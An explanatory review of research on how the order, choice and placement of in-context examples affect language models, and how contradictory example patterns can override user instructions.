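On average, sensitivity to the order of examples was 1.97 percentage points and sensitivity to the choice of examples was 2.25 points, only 14% more. Choice mattered 9% more than order in classification and 46% more in tasks with free-form answers. It mattered 67% more than order for Gemma-3-27B, but 15% less for GPT-5 nano.

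These two measures tend to look alike partly because of how they are built. Each accuracy in the grid can be split into four parts:

$$a_{ij} = \mu + s_i + o_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_i$ is the advantage of a set in any order, $o_j$ is the advantage of an order for any set, and $e_{ij}$ is the effect specific to one combination of set and order. Order sensitivity includes variation in $o$ and $e$, and selection sensitivity includes variation in $s$ and $e$. If $e$ is large, the two sensitivities will be similar even if $s$ and $o$ are very different. For example, standard deviations of 1.9 points for $e$, 1.2 for $s$ and 0.5 for $o$ would fit the reported averages. An operator with a fixed set of examples can still expect a change of order to matter about as much as Li and colleagues found, but their averages don't show that some orders are good for example sets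 in general.

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders, which is much smaller than a fall from 93% to 54%. There are large exceptions, such as a standard deviation of 8.8 points across orders when Llama-3.1-8B sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. In a separate test of 128 orders on this task, the model's accuracy averaged 32.6%, and the best order gave 64.3%.

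### Where the block of examples goes

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, studied how the position of demonstrations affects a model's scores. They moved an unchanged block of five demonstrations between four positions: the start of the system prompt (before the instructions), the end of the system prompt, the start of the user's message (before the question), and the end of the user's message (after the question). They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on eight tasks. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

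| Model and task | Start of system prompt | End of system prompt | Start of user message | End of user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models, MMLU | 68.9 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 45.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, news topics | 76 | 73 | 69 | 56 |
| Cohere 8B, MMLU | 94 | 92 | 93 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B, MMLU | 79 | 77 | 81 | 77 |
| Llama 3 70B, grade-school mathematics (F1) | 6 | 6 | 12 | 42 |

Cobbina and Zhou conclude that demonstrations work best at the start of the prompt, but their statistical tests on MMLU show only that placing them after the question was significantly worse than each of the other three positions, which did not differ significantly from one another. On other tasks, the advantage of early positions was clearest for small models. Llama 3 70B most often did best with the demonstrations at the start of the user's message.

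One-way attention may explain why models do so poorly when the demonstrations come last. If the demonstrations follow the question, the model processes the question without any information about them, and the text just before its answer is a solved example of something else. The model might then continue the list or answer the wrong question. Cohere 8B's score of 5% is far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the model probably gave answers in the wrong form or to the wrong question. Nobody has tested this explanation. The scores may also not be fully reliable, because it is odd for an 8-billion-weight model to get 94% on a test where Qwen's 72-billion-weight model gets 83%.

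The position of the demonstrations also changed individual answers. When Qwen 1.5B classified news by topic, moving the demonstrations from the start of the user's message changed up to 45.5% of its predictions. Larger models usually changed fewer answers. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, moving the demonstrations to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of answers in Llama 3 3B and under 10% in the 70B version. Accuracy couldn't have revealed these changes, because all the models scored close to one in three, the same as guessing.

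Nearly all summaries counted as changed when the demonstrations came last. Cobbina and Zhou counted a change whenever a summary's score for word overlap with the reference summary moved by more than 0.05, so fairly minor rewording could be enough.

All of these results come from tasks in which the examples and the instructions agree, so they don't show which should come last when the two conflict.

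### Interference from earlier examples

A long conversation can contain several sets of demonstrations. A user might ask the model to label ten reviews by sentiment and then label the next ten by film genre. The sentiment examples stay in the prompt and may affect the new task.

In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of switch in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic functions. Each example was a pair of numbers $x = (x_1, x_2)$ with an output $y$. In a linear task, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with weights drawn at random for each prompt. In a quadratic task, $y = (w_1x_1^2 + w_2x_2^2)/\sqrt{3}$. The model had to work out the function from the examples and predict the output for a new input. Each training prompt contained only one function.

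The test prompts contained up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, then a quadratic query. Without the linear examples, the models' error was almost zero after more than two quadratic examples. Linear examples raised the error, and more of them generally raised it further. Additional quadratic examples lowered it again, but each one helped less than the last, especially after many linear examples. The same pattern appeared when the quadratic examples came first and the query was linear.

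The one exception was that when the prompt had very few quadratic examples, a few linear ones could reduce the error. Rød and colleagues suggest that the linear examples pushed the model towards quadratic functions with small coefficients, which are safer guesses when there is little evidence.

How well a model recovered depended on its training. Models trained on linear functions first and only quadratic functions afterwards recovered fastest on quadratic queries, while models trained on a random mixture throughout recovered least. The first group had partly forgotten linear functions, so linear examples were less likely to mislead them. For the same reason, they did much worse when they had to switch to linear functions.

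Rød and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to large language models. Their models were never trained on prompts in which the task changes, so treating all the examples as evidence about one function was reasonable. A commercial chat model has probably been trained on many conversations that change subject, and the user can announce the change in words.

However, there is some evidence of interference in a real language model. Rød and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Vicuna-13B answered questions about short stories. It answered every question correctly when each story had its own prompt, but only about 75% when eight stories shared one. Summarising the earlier stories didn't prevent the decline, but deleting the oldest ones kept performance stable. The stories supplied facts to look up rather than demonstrations, so this supports only the general idea that old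 material in a prompt can interfere with new material.

### Do more examples or stronger models remove the effect?

In the early studies, adding examples did little to reduce sensitivity to order. Zhao and colleagues still saw a large spread with 16 examples, and Lu and colleagues found that the spread could grow as examples were added. Later work on much longer prompts found that order matters less as examples accumulate, at least in classification. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) also reports a minor effect in classification and regression, with a standard deviation across orders of only about 11% of the average loss.

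Reasoning tasks may be different. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests demonstrations with full written solutions and reports that results vary more between orders as the number of demonstrations grows. The paper's own repeat of the experiment supports this only in part. For Qwen2.5-14B on geometry, the standard deviation across orders rose from 0.8 points with 16 examples to 1.6 with 90. For Qwen3-14B on number theory, it was 0.9 points with 16 examples and 0.8 with 128. Each figure comes from only five orders, too few to distinguish a standard deviation of 0.8 from one of 1.6 with any confidence.

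The source of the examples made a bigger difference. Across different orders, the standard deviation of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 3.6 to 8.1 points with the dataset's own geometry solutions and 0.7 to 1.6 points with solutions the model had written itself. Average accuracy was also higher with the model's own solutions, even though Chung and colleagues had deliberately chosen ones with wrong final answers. They suggest that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily.

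Larger models are often more stable, but not on every task. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-3 with 175 billion weights had a standard deviation across prompts of 0.6 points when classifying film-review sentiment and 7.3 points when telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Li and colleagues found that order sensitivity fell from 2.2 to 1.2 points between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models but rose from 1.8 to 2.8 points in the Llama 3 family. GPT-5 nano had a standard deviation of 6.1 points on the encyclopedia task and 1.0 on grade-school mathematics.

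Chung and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, with the same worked solutions in two orders, one that moved gradually between related topics and one that changed direction abruptly. With 16 geometry examples, accuracy was 80.4% in the gradual order and 72.7% in the abrupt one. With 128 examples, the difference shrank to 0.6 points. But in number theory, the difference was 2.4 points with 16 examples and 3.2 with 128. The number of examples therefore had no consistent effect on how much order mattered, even within one model.

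The largest order effects in recent models come from a related task, in which the model is given many instances to process rather than demonstrations to learn from. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) arranged these instances by label in set patterns. Accuracy differed between the best and worst patterns by at least 40 points in every model, and by about 90 in Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Models generally did best when the instances with the majority label came first, the opposite of what we would expect from a simple recency bias. Because the task was different and the patterns were deliberately lopsided, these gaps are a poor guide to the effect of randomly shuffling good demonstrations. But they show that recent models can still be highly sensitive to order.

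### Searching for a good order

An operator can look for an order that works well, but can't try them all when there are many examples. Four examples have 24 possible orders, eight have 40,320, and sixteen have about 21 trillion. Operators usually try a random selection of orders on labelled test questions and keep the best.

Li and colleagues found that about 250 labelled questions were enough to choose a good order. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders gave at least 98% of the accuracy of the best order among the 128 they sampled. The 98% overstates the benefit of searching, since a random order often comes close too. For Qwen2.5-7B on one news task, the average order already gave 96% of the best accuracy. Trying 128 orders on 250 questions takes 32,000 model answers, and the search has to be repeated for each new task. The best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than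 a random order on another.

Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, search more selectively. They give each example $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and build an order by repeatedly drawing from the examples not yet used, with probabilities

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_{j \text{ unused}} e^{\theta_j}}$$

These search methods start with equal scores, test a batch of orders, adjust the scores to favour the best fifth, and repeat. On five classification tasks, one version raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy over an unsearched order by 3.0 points with four examples and 3.5 with 32. Random search with the same number of candidates gained 2.6 and 1.7 points, so adjusting the scores improves on random search mainly when there are many examples.

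Some methods for choosing an order need no labelled questions. Lu and colleagues had the model generate its own test inputs and chose orders that made it use the labels evenly, which improved accuracy by a relative 13%. This method seems to help newer models less. In Batorski and Swoboda's tests, Qwen2.5-7B did no better with it than with an order chosen without a search. Chung and colleagues instead arrange worked solutions so that neighbours are related and the topic changes gradually. Finding such an order takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor for up to 128 examples. Reordering this way raised GPT-5.2's geometry accuracy by 5.4 points with 64 examples but by only 0.2 with 128, and the gain depends on how good the original order was.

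### Training the effect away

Searching for a good order leaves the model as sensitive to order as before. The alternative is to train it on shuffled prompts, but this can make its answers more consistent and less accurate. *Towards Order Fairness* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with a version that repeated each training question with its examples in eight orders. It measured consistency as the share of eight orders that led to a model's most common answer. For Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school mathematics, consistency rose from 56.9% to 59.0%, while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 14.4%.

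Chu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers instead of having it imitate given ones. The model answers each question in several orders and gets one point for each correct answer. Suppose it is right in six orders out of eight, and the average for all questions in the batch is 0.5. All eight answers get a bonus of 0.25 because the question's average, 0.75, is above the batch average. The six correct answers get another 0.25 because they scored above the question's own average, and the two wrong ones lose 0.75. The method weights these two parts before adding them. A question that the model gets wrong in every order earns no bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for consistency alone. Chu and colleagues report gains in both accuracy and consistency on mathematics, sentiment and questions with retrieved documents.

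Xiang and colleagues target one-way attention, the cause they proposed. They fine-tune a model to make its vectors for an early example resemble those it would compute if that example came last, and to make its final states similar across different orders. The fine-tuning needs no labels, and it reduced order sensitivity even with new examples and a different number of them. Letting all prompt tokens attend to one another would be more direct, but a model trained with one-way attention performs much worse after that change unless it is retrained.

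Both methods require access to the model's weights, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have. Reinforcement learning also requires questions with checkable answers, and the model must answer each training question once for every order of the examples.

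## What happens when examples contradict an instruction?

Suppose the film-review prompt asks for labels in English, but every demonstration has its label in French. The model can't follow both the instruction and the examples. Researchers usually measure the outcome of such conflicts with the instruction-following rate, the share of trials in which the model follows the instruction rather than the pattern in the examples.

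In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested 16 instructions against up to 50 examples that broke them. On the simplest instructions, the average rate ranged from 1% to 99% across 13 models.

### One trial

In the first message of a typical trial, the user tells the model to answer "USA" to every question in the conversation, then asks who wrote *Anna Karenina*. The researchers wrote the reply, "EU", and put it in the prompt as if the model had given it. The user then asks for the chemical symbol for oxygen, and the scripted reply is again "EU". After a set number of these replies, the user asks one more question, such as the atomic number of carbon, and the model writes its own answer. "USA" counts as following the instruction and "EU" as following the pattern.

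Camassa and Shiller tested twelve values of $N$, the number of scripted replies, from 1 to 50. They ran 35 sets of questions for each value, which gives 420 trials per model and instruction. The model always produced its most probable answer.

Five of the instructions required a fixed output like "USA". Eight others set a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the scripted replies translated it into French, or writing code in JavaScript when the replies used Python. The remaining three belong to a follow-up experiment.

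### How quickly the pattern takes over

The table shows each model's average instruction-following rate and the smallest tested number of scripted replies at which the rate was 50% or lower. GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning.

| Model | Fixed outputs: average | Fixed outputs: replies to reach 50% | Tasks: average | Tasks: replies to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | Never | 70% | 22 |
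| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
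| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed outputs, a single contradictory reply cut four models' compliance with the instruction to 50% or below. Camassa and Shiller write that six models were still above 50% after three replies, but the crossing points in their table show only four. Llama 3.3, the main exception, still obeyed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 contradictory replies, and nobody has explained why.

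The averages mostly reflect short conversations, because half of the twelve values of $N$ are 8 or lower. Claude Opus's average of 49% therefore doesn't mean that it would obey the instruction about half the time in a long conversation.

Larger models weren't reliably better. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma did better than the 27-billion one with fixed outputs, and the smaller Qwen did better than the larger one with both fixed outputs and tasks. Scores on tests of hard science questions and instruction-following did not correlate significantly with the fixed-output rates. For tasks, the correlation with the instruction-following test was 0.55, just short of significance. An experiment with only 13 models can easily miss a moderate relationship, so Camassa and Shiller's phrase "largely uncorrelated" is better supported for fixed outputs than for tasks.

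The instruction also came from the user. The system prompt contained only a statement that the model was a helpful assistant, so an operator can't infer from these rates how well the model would follow a rule in the system prompt.

### One-word and varied answers

The average rate over all models was 27% with fixed outputs and 43% with tasks. Unlike fixed outputs, tasks require the model to use the question, and their scripted replies vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller separated these two differences in the follow-up experiment. They instructed three models to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", while the scripted replies always read "economics". Two other instructions were to write a few sentences of facts on a set topic, whatever the question was, while the scripted replies varied and were about a different topic.

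| Instruction | Must use the question | Scripted replies vary | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | No | No | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | Yes | No | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Geography facts, against animal facts | No | Yes | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Animal facts, against geography facts | No | Yes | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Average of the eight tasks | Yes | Yes | 38% | 57% | 70% |

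In Gemma and GPT-5.2, whether the replies varied made a large difference, and whether they used the question made a small one. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output is the main source of robustness. But Llama 3.3 followed the instruction far less often when the replies varied. Camassa and Shiller attribute this exception to scores near the ceiling in both follow-ups. Scores on the classification task were near the ceiling, but rates of 51% and 73% are not. Llama 3.1 also did worse on tasks than on fixed outputs.

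Varied replies were also longer than one-word replies, and no condition used long, identical replies, so the gain could come partly from length. Camassa and Shiller suggest that a repeated word is easy for induction heads to copy, while varied text depends more on function-vector heads. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't examine any model's internals.

Most chat products produce varied text, so the fixed-output rates probably exaggerate how weak these products are. The film-review service is closer to the fixed-output case because it always returns one of two words.

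### Instructions that agree with training

Two pairs of fixed outputs tested whether the content of the instruction matters. In the first pair, the model was told to always answer "I love being helpful" while the scripted replies read "I hate being helpful", or the reverse. The second pair did the same with claims that the Earth is round or flat. The average rate was 32% for "I love being helpful" and 18% for "I hate being helpful", and 33% for the round Earth and 23% for the flat one.

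A few models produced most of this difference. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions that agreed with its trained values and knowledge 87% of the time, but followed the opposite instructions only 6% of the time. The difference was 28 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 22 for GPT-5.2. In eight of the 13 models it was 4 points or less, in some cases because the model rarely followed either kind of instruction.

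Swapping the two sentences changes the pattern as well as the instruction. When the instruction asked for the opposite of the sentence Opus was trained to affirm, the scripted replies contained that sentence. Assuming that nearly all the answers that didn't follow the instruction followed the pattern, Opus produced that sentence 87% of the time when told to and about 94% of the time when told to produce the opposite. Its answer depended very little on the instruction. A strong preference for certain content explains this better than a greater tendency to follow good instructions. For the neutral choice between "USA" and "EU", the published averages imply that Opus followed the instruction about 60% of the time.

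The Bayesian account of examples predicts an effect like this. In Bigelow and colleagues' model, changing the prior changes how many examples it takes to switch behaviour, and a trained preference could act as such a prior. But the effect was inconsistent across models when they had to work the preference into a longer answer. Instructions to express a liking for being helpful scored 48 points higher than the opposite instructions in GPT-5.2, only 1 point higher in Opus, and 51 points lower in Kimi K2.

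### Reasoning before the answer

Camassa and Shiller tested GPT-5.2 and Hermes-4 with and without written reasoning. On fixed outputs, reasoning raised the average rate from 17% to 64% in GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 68% in Hermes-4. On tasks, it raised the rate from 57% to 92% in GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% in Hermes-4.

The 17% for GPT-5.2 conflicts with the 10% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Temperature, which controls randomness, can't be the reason because it was zero in both cases. The task averages agree exactly, so the discrepancy is confined to fixed outputs. The reasoning version has a similar discrepancy, with 64% in this comparison and 53% in a later one.

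One possible cause is that the comparison left out the two instructions that go against a model's training. An average of 10% over five instructions, with a gap of 22 points between agreeable and disagreeable ones, requires a rate of about 22% for the two agreeable instructions and nearly zero for the two disagreeable ones. That leaves at most 6% for the neutral instruction. Averaging only the agreeable and neutral ones gives

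$$\frac{22 + 22 + 6}{3} \approx 17\%$$

This matches the puzzling figure, but the published numbers can't confirm it. The conclusion about reasoning is the same either way, since the gain is 43 points with the lower pair of figures and 47 with the higher pair.

Reasoning can fail in different ways. In one trial with "USA" and "EU", Hermes-4 failed to act on a correct conclusion. It wrote that the earlier replies were mistakes and that every answer from then on should be "USA", but then answered "EU". In another, after 43 French translations, it reasoned that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake, and translated into French. That may be a sensible judgment about what the user wanted. Camassa and Shiller present these as illustrations and don't report how common each kind of failure is.

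### Where in training the resistance appears

The developer of OLMo publishes versions of the model from several stages of training, so Camassa and Shiller could compare them. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good responses. The second, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. The third is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

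| OLMo 3.1 32B after | Fixed outputs: one reply | Fixed outputs: average | Tasks: one reply | Tasks: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Preference optimization | 85% | 11% | 94% | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning | about the same | 11% | about the same | 22% |

Preference optimization made the model much better at resisting a single contradictory reply, but it helped little with long patterns. With fixed outputs, the rate of following the instruction fell to zero by 16 replies in all three versions. Reinforcement learning added no measurable improvement, perhaps because solving problems with checkable answers rarely requires a model to resist its own earlier replies. These results come from one model trained in one order, so they don't show that preference optimization is generally the stage that matters.

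### Can a model predict what it will do?

In a separate set of trials, the researchers asked each model, just before the final question, whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. For the fixed outputs, the models predicted correctly 83.5% of the time on average. Always predicting "the pattern" would have been right about 73% of the time, because the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials.

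In 14.3% of trials, the models predicted that they would follow the instruction. Their predictions were therefore nearly always correct for models that rarely followed it, but often wrong for models that followed it more. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials but followed it in 93%, so its predictions were correct in only 21%.

Asking a model to predict its behavior also changed that behavior. With the request, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in 33% of trials, up from 10% without it, while Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 41% to 14%. The request mentions both the instructed answer and the pattern, so it may strengthen the influence of the instruction on some models and of the pattern on others. An operator shouldn't rely on a model's prediction of whether it will follow a rule.

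### Is it the pattern or the distance?

Each added reply strengthens the pattern, but it also moves the instruction further from the final question. Camassa and Shiller note this growing distance, but none of their conditions separates its effect from that of the stronger pattern. A control could insert irrelevant text after the instruction while keeping the number of contradictory replies the same. If the model obeyed less often as the inserted text grew, distance would be part of the cause.

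Distance could well matter, but it's an unlikely cause of the fastest drops. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that a longer prompt alone can lower performance, even when the added text is only whitespace. With fixed outputs, however, nine of the 13 models fell to 50% or below within three replies, and three short questions with answers of a few words add very little text.

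Varied replies of a few sentences about animals put the instruction much further back in the prompt than the one-word reply "EU" does, yet Gemma and GPT-5.2 followed it more often with the longer replies. For these two models, the repetitiveness of the pattern seems to matter more than distance. Llama 3.3 followed the instruction less often with longer replies, as one would expect if distance were its main weakness.

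In another test, the replies were the same but the instruction included a warning that the researchers had scripted them. The rate rose from 14% to 54% in Gemma-3 12B and from 8% to 35% in the 27B version. This suggests that how the model interprets the replies matters, as well as their number. But the warning also repeated the instruction, which may have contributed to the rise, and the average gain over six models was 8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute that to noise from the smaller sample of 15 trials at each number of replies, but noise is a hard way to explain a 48-point drop over many such groups of trials.

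*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) includes the missing kind of control. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. In each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The number of turns stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the content of the history. They scored each new addition relative to the previous total, so an error in the history didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

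Length and earlier errors both lowered accuracy. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and more errors in the history lowered it further. Models with over 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by the errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

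This supports the view that scripted replies do more than take up space. It doesn't show how much of the decline in Camassa and Shiller's trials comes from distance, because wrong sums don't form a consistent pattern that competes with a rule. Experiments without a competing rule often leave the same ambiguity between distance and imitation. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that models often repeated wrong answers from earlier in the conversation, and that performance fell by at least a further 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents imitate their own past actions more strongly when the history is longer, even in identical situations. In both cases, a longer history also contains more to imitate.

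Putting the instruction last gives a very different result. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) tested a new instruction placed after 20,000 tokens of contradictory history, and in its pattern-override cases the models followed that instruction 90 to 100% of the time. The models and tasks differ from Camassa and Shiller's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. A later instruction is also easier to understand as a change of mind, which would make models more likely to follow it even if distance had no effect.

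The order of a prompt's parts isn't always obvious to the operator. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6.2*, one of the company's interfaces now places top-level instructions after the rest of the input for models from GPT-6.2 onward. These instructions would come after any examples, the reverse of the order in Camassa and Shiller's trials.

### A single sentence of usage

Even a single example can conflict with an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) gave a model a rule about a word's meaning, then one sentence that used a word in a certain way. They tested 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words on only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

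Suppose the rule is that "letter" should mean *mouse*. The model must then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Without the rule, the average probability of the ordinary word, here "mouse", was 18%, and that of "letter" was close to zero. With the rule, "letter" rose to 59% and "mouse" fell to 2%. (The words are an illustration, and the percentages are averages over all pairs.)

The researchers then inserted a sentence between the rule and the test without explaining how it related to the rule. The sentence's effect depended on that relationship.

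| Rule | Inserted sentence | Word the rule favours | Effect of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means *mouse* | The letter eats crumbs | "letter" | Almost none |
| "Letter" means *mouse* | The mouse eats crumbs | "letter" | The preference flips to "mouse" |
| "Mouse" means *letter* | The letter eats crumbs | "mouse" | The preference flips to "letter" |
| "Mouse" means *letter* | The mouse eats crumbs | "mouse" | "Mouse" becomes less likely, but "letter" gains little |

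Without a rule, the inserted sentence had hardly any effect, so the reversal needs both the rule and the sentence. Goworek and Dubossarsky interpret this as the model reinterpreting the rule in light of later usage. Four other wordings of the rule, tested on 56 pairs, gave the same general pattern.

In the first three rows of the table, the model ends up preferring whichever word the inserted sentence contained. A simpler explanation may be priming, where the model just repeats a recent word that the rule had already made relevant. The fourth row doesn't fit, because "mouse" became less likely after a sentence that contained it. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their results can't rule out priming.

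The rule also specified how the model should *interpret* a word, while the test measured which word the model would *produce*. A person who agrees to read "letter" as *mouse* hasn't necessarily agreed to write "letter" when they mean a mouse. This makes the rule less definite than "always answer USA", so more depends on how the word is used.

### Scrambled instructions

With enough examples, a model may hardly need a readable instruction. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) replaced the task description with random words and kept the examples intact. The experiments tested four models, including GPT-4o, on nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of zeros. Prompts had between zero and 100 examples.

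Accuracy with the scrambled prompts started low, in some cases at zero, but rose about two and a half times as steeply as accuracy with clearly described prompts. By 50 to 100 examples, it came close to or matched accuracy with the clear prompts. De Wynter counted a difference of no more than one standard deviation as a match, which is generous because accuracy with scrambled prompts had a standard deviation of 18 to 22 points across the different numbers of examples. Formatting may also explain part of the early deficit, since answers in the wrong format counted as errors.

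Leaving out the instruction had a similar effect. Without it, accuracy on one maze task averaged 9% with two examples and 77% with 100, the best result of any method on that task. Scrambling the worked solutions inside the examples was much more harmful, with accuracy averaging only 23% across all numbers of examples.

De Wynter explains the result with a formula much like the Bayesian one given earlier, in which the instruction's relative contribution shrinks as examples accumulate. Suppose the instruction provides $c$ nats of evidence for the right task, and each of $N$ examples provides $e$ nats. The instruction's share of the evidence is

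$$\frac{c}{c + Ne}$$

With $c = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, this share is 50% at eight examples and 7% at 100. The 100 examples supply 50 nats, and scrambling the instruction then makes little difference to the answer.

When the examples contradict the instruction, their evidence counts against it, so the total in its favor is $c - Ne$. This total reaches zero at eight examples and is negative after that. The same arithmetic therefore predicts that enough examples make an instruction unnecessary if they agree with it and overrule it if they contradict it. De Wynter's experiments test only the first case, because random words contain no instruction for the examples to contradict. They show that many examples can replace an instruction, but not that they can overrule one.

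Real models may also depart from this arithmetic. Bigelow and colleagues found that each additional example has less effect, so it would take more examples to override the instruction. The differences between Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 235B suggest that an instruction as explicit as "always answer USA" might have far more influence than eight examples on one model and less than a single example on another.

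### When following the examples is reasonable

People also use context to interpret instructions, so a model that follows the pattern in its examples over an instruction may not be failing. Goworek and Dubossarsky give the example of someone who says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left. The listener may reasonably leave the kettle alone, even though the speaker hasn't withdrawn the request.

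Demonstrations are useful for the same reason. If a prompt asks for reviews to be labelled positive or negative and every example uses "pos" or "neg", the operator almost certainly wants the short forms. The case of the 43 French translations is less clear-cut than it first appears. The user asked for Russian, repeatedly received French, and kept asking questions without complaining. A human translator might well conclude that French was fine, though a careful one would check.

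OpenAI's *Model Spec* supports arguments for following either the instruction or the examples. It gives the assistant's earlier messages no authority and notes that developers can insert assistant messages the model never wrote, so a run of French replies can't count as an order to use French. But it also says that an instruction doesn't apply if the model suspects the instruction is mistaken. Earlier replies might be evidence of such a mistake even though they have no authority.

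This defence works best when the instruction is vague or the examples suggest a plausible correction. It is weak for "USA" and "EU", where the instruction explicitly covers every question and nothing suggests that the user would prefer the other answer. Telling the models that someone had scripted the replies also didn't remove the effect. With that warning, Claude Sonnet followed the instruction only 46% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 11%, which suggests that the models weren't following the pattern only because they inferred a change of mind.

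Examples can also influence reasoning models when the prompt explicitly rejects them. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models failed attempts at problems, including a number puzzle in which the structure of each solution can be compared exactly. The new solutions tended to resemble the failed ones. Labelling an attempt as incorrect generally didn't remove this bias, even though the label gives a model no good reason to repeat the attempt's structure.

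## Do examples draw attention away from instructions?

In Camassa and Shiller's trials, many models stopped following the instructions even though the wording stayed in the prompt unchanged. One simple explanation is attention dilution, in which the examples take attention weight from the instructions. Testing this requires evidence about both behaviour and attention weights.

### What the softmax implies

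Take one head at the position where the model is about to answer. For any group of tokens $G$, let $Z_G = \sum_{j \in G} e^{s_j}$ be the sum of their exponentiated scores. If the prompt contains only an instruction $I$ and a query $Q$, the instruction's share of the attention weight is

$$m_0 = \frac{Z_I}{Z_I + Z_Q}$$

Adding examples $E$ puts another term in the denominator:

$$m_1 = \frac{Z_I}{Z_I + Z_Q + Z_E} = (1 - \lambda)\, m_0, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_E}{Z_I + Z_Q + Z_E}$$

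Here $\lambda$ is the share of the head's attention weight that goes to the examples. If it is 60%, the instruction's weight is 60% lower than it would be without the examples, provided the other scores stay the same.

Suppose the instruction has 50 tokens with a score of 2 and the query has 150 tokens with a score of 0. Someone then adds 800 tokens of examples.

| Added text | Instruction | Query | Examples |
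|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 29% | |
| 800 tokens with a score of 0 | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| 800 tokens with a score of −3 | 66% | 27% | 7% |

The prompt is the same length in the last two rows, so length alone doesn't determine the loss. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a single token with a score of 6 would cut the instruction's share to 40%, a much larger loss than that from 800 tokens with a score of −3 each. A few one-word replies could therefore greatly reduce an instruction's share if they match the head's query.

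Attention sinks reduce the effect. If the same head also has a sink with a score of 8, the instruction starts with 10.6% of the weight and still has 8.6% after adding 800 example tokens with a score of 0. Most of the weight that moves to the examples comes from the sink.

The calculation assumes that adding examples doesn't change the other attention scores, which may not hold in real models. An instruction placed before the examples keeps the same key and value vectors, because tokens can't attend to later ones. But the position that produces the answer comes after the examples, so its query vector can change. In many models, the score also depends on the distance between tokens, which the examples increase. Gao and Gao's reader heads gave matching examples a roughly fixed share of attention however many there were, which shows that the formula with constant scores can fail.

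### Measurements of lost attention

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners*, derived the same split while examining a claim that examples work like extra training. That claim relied on simplified attention without the softmax, in which examples add their own contribution and leave the query's unchanged. With the softmax, the examples also shrink the query's contribution, multiplying it by $1 - \lambda$.

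They then had LongChat-7B, an open model with a long context window, count how often the letter A appeared in a set of candidates. The average attention weight on each query token fell as they added demonstrations. When they fixed the number of demonstrations at 100 and added blank spaces to the end of each one, both attention to the query and accuracy fell.
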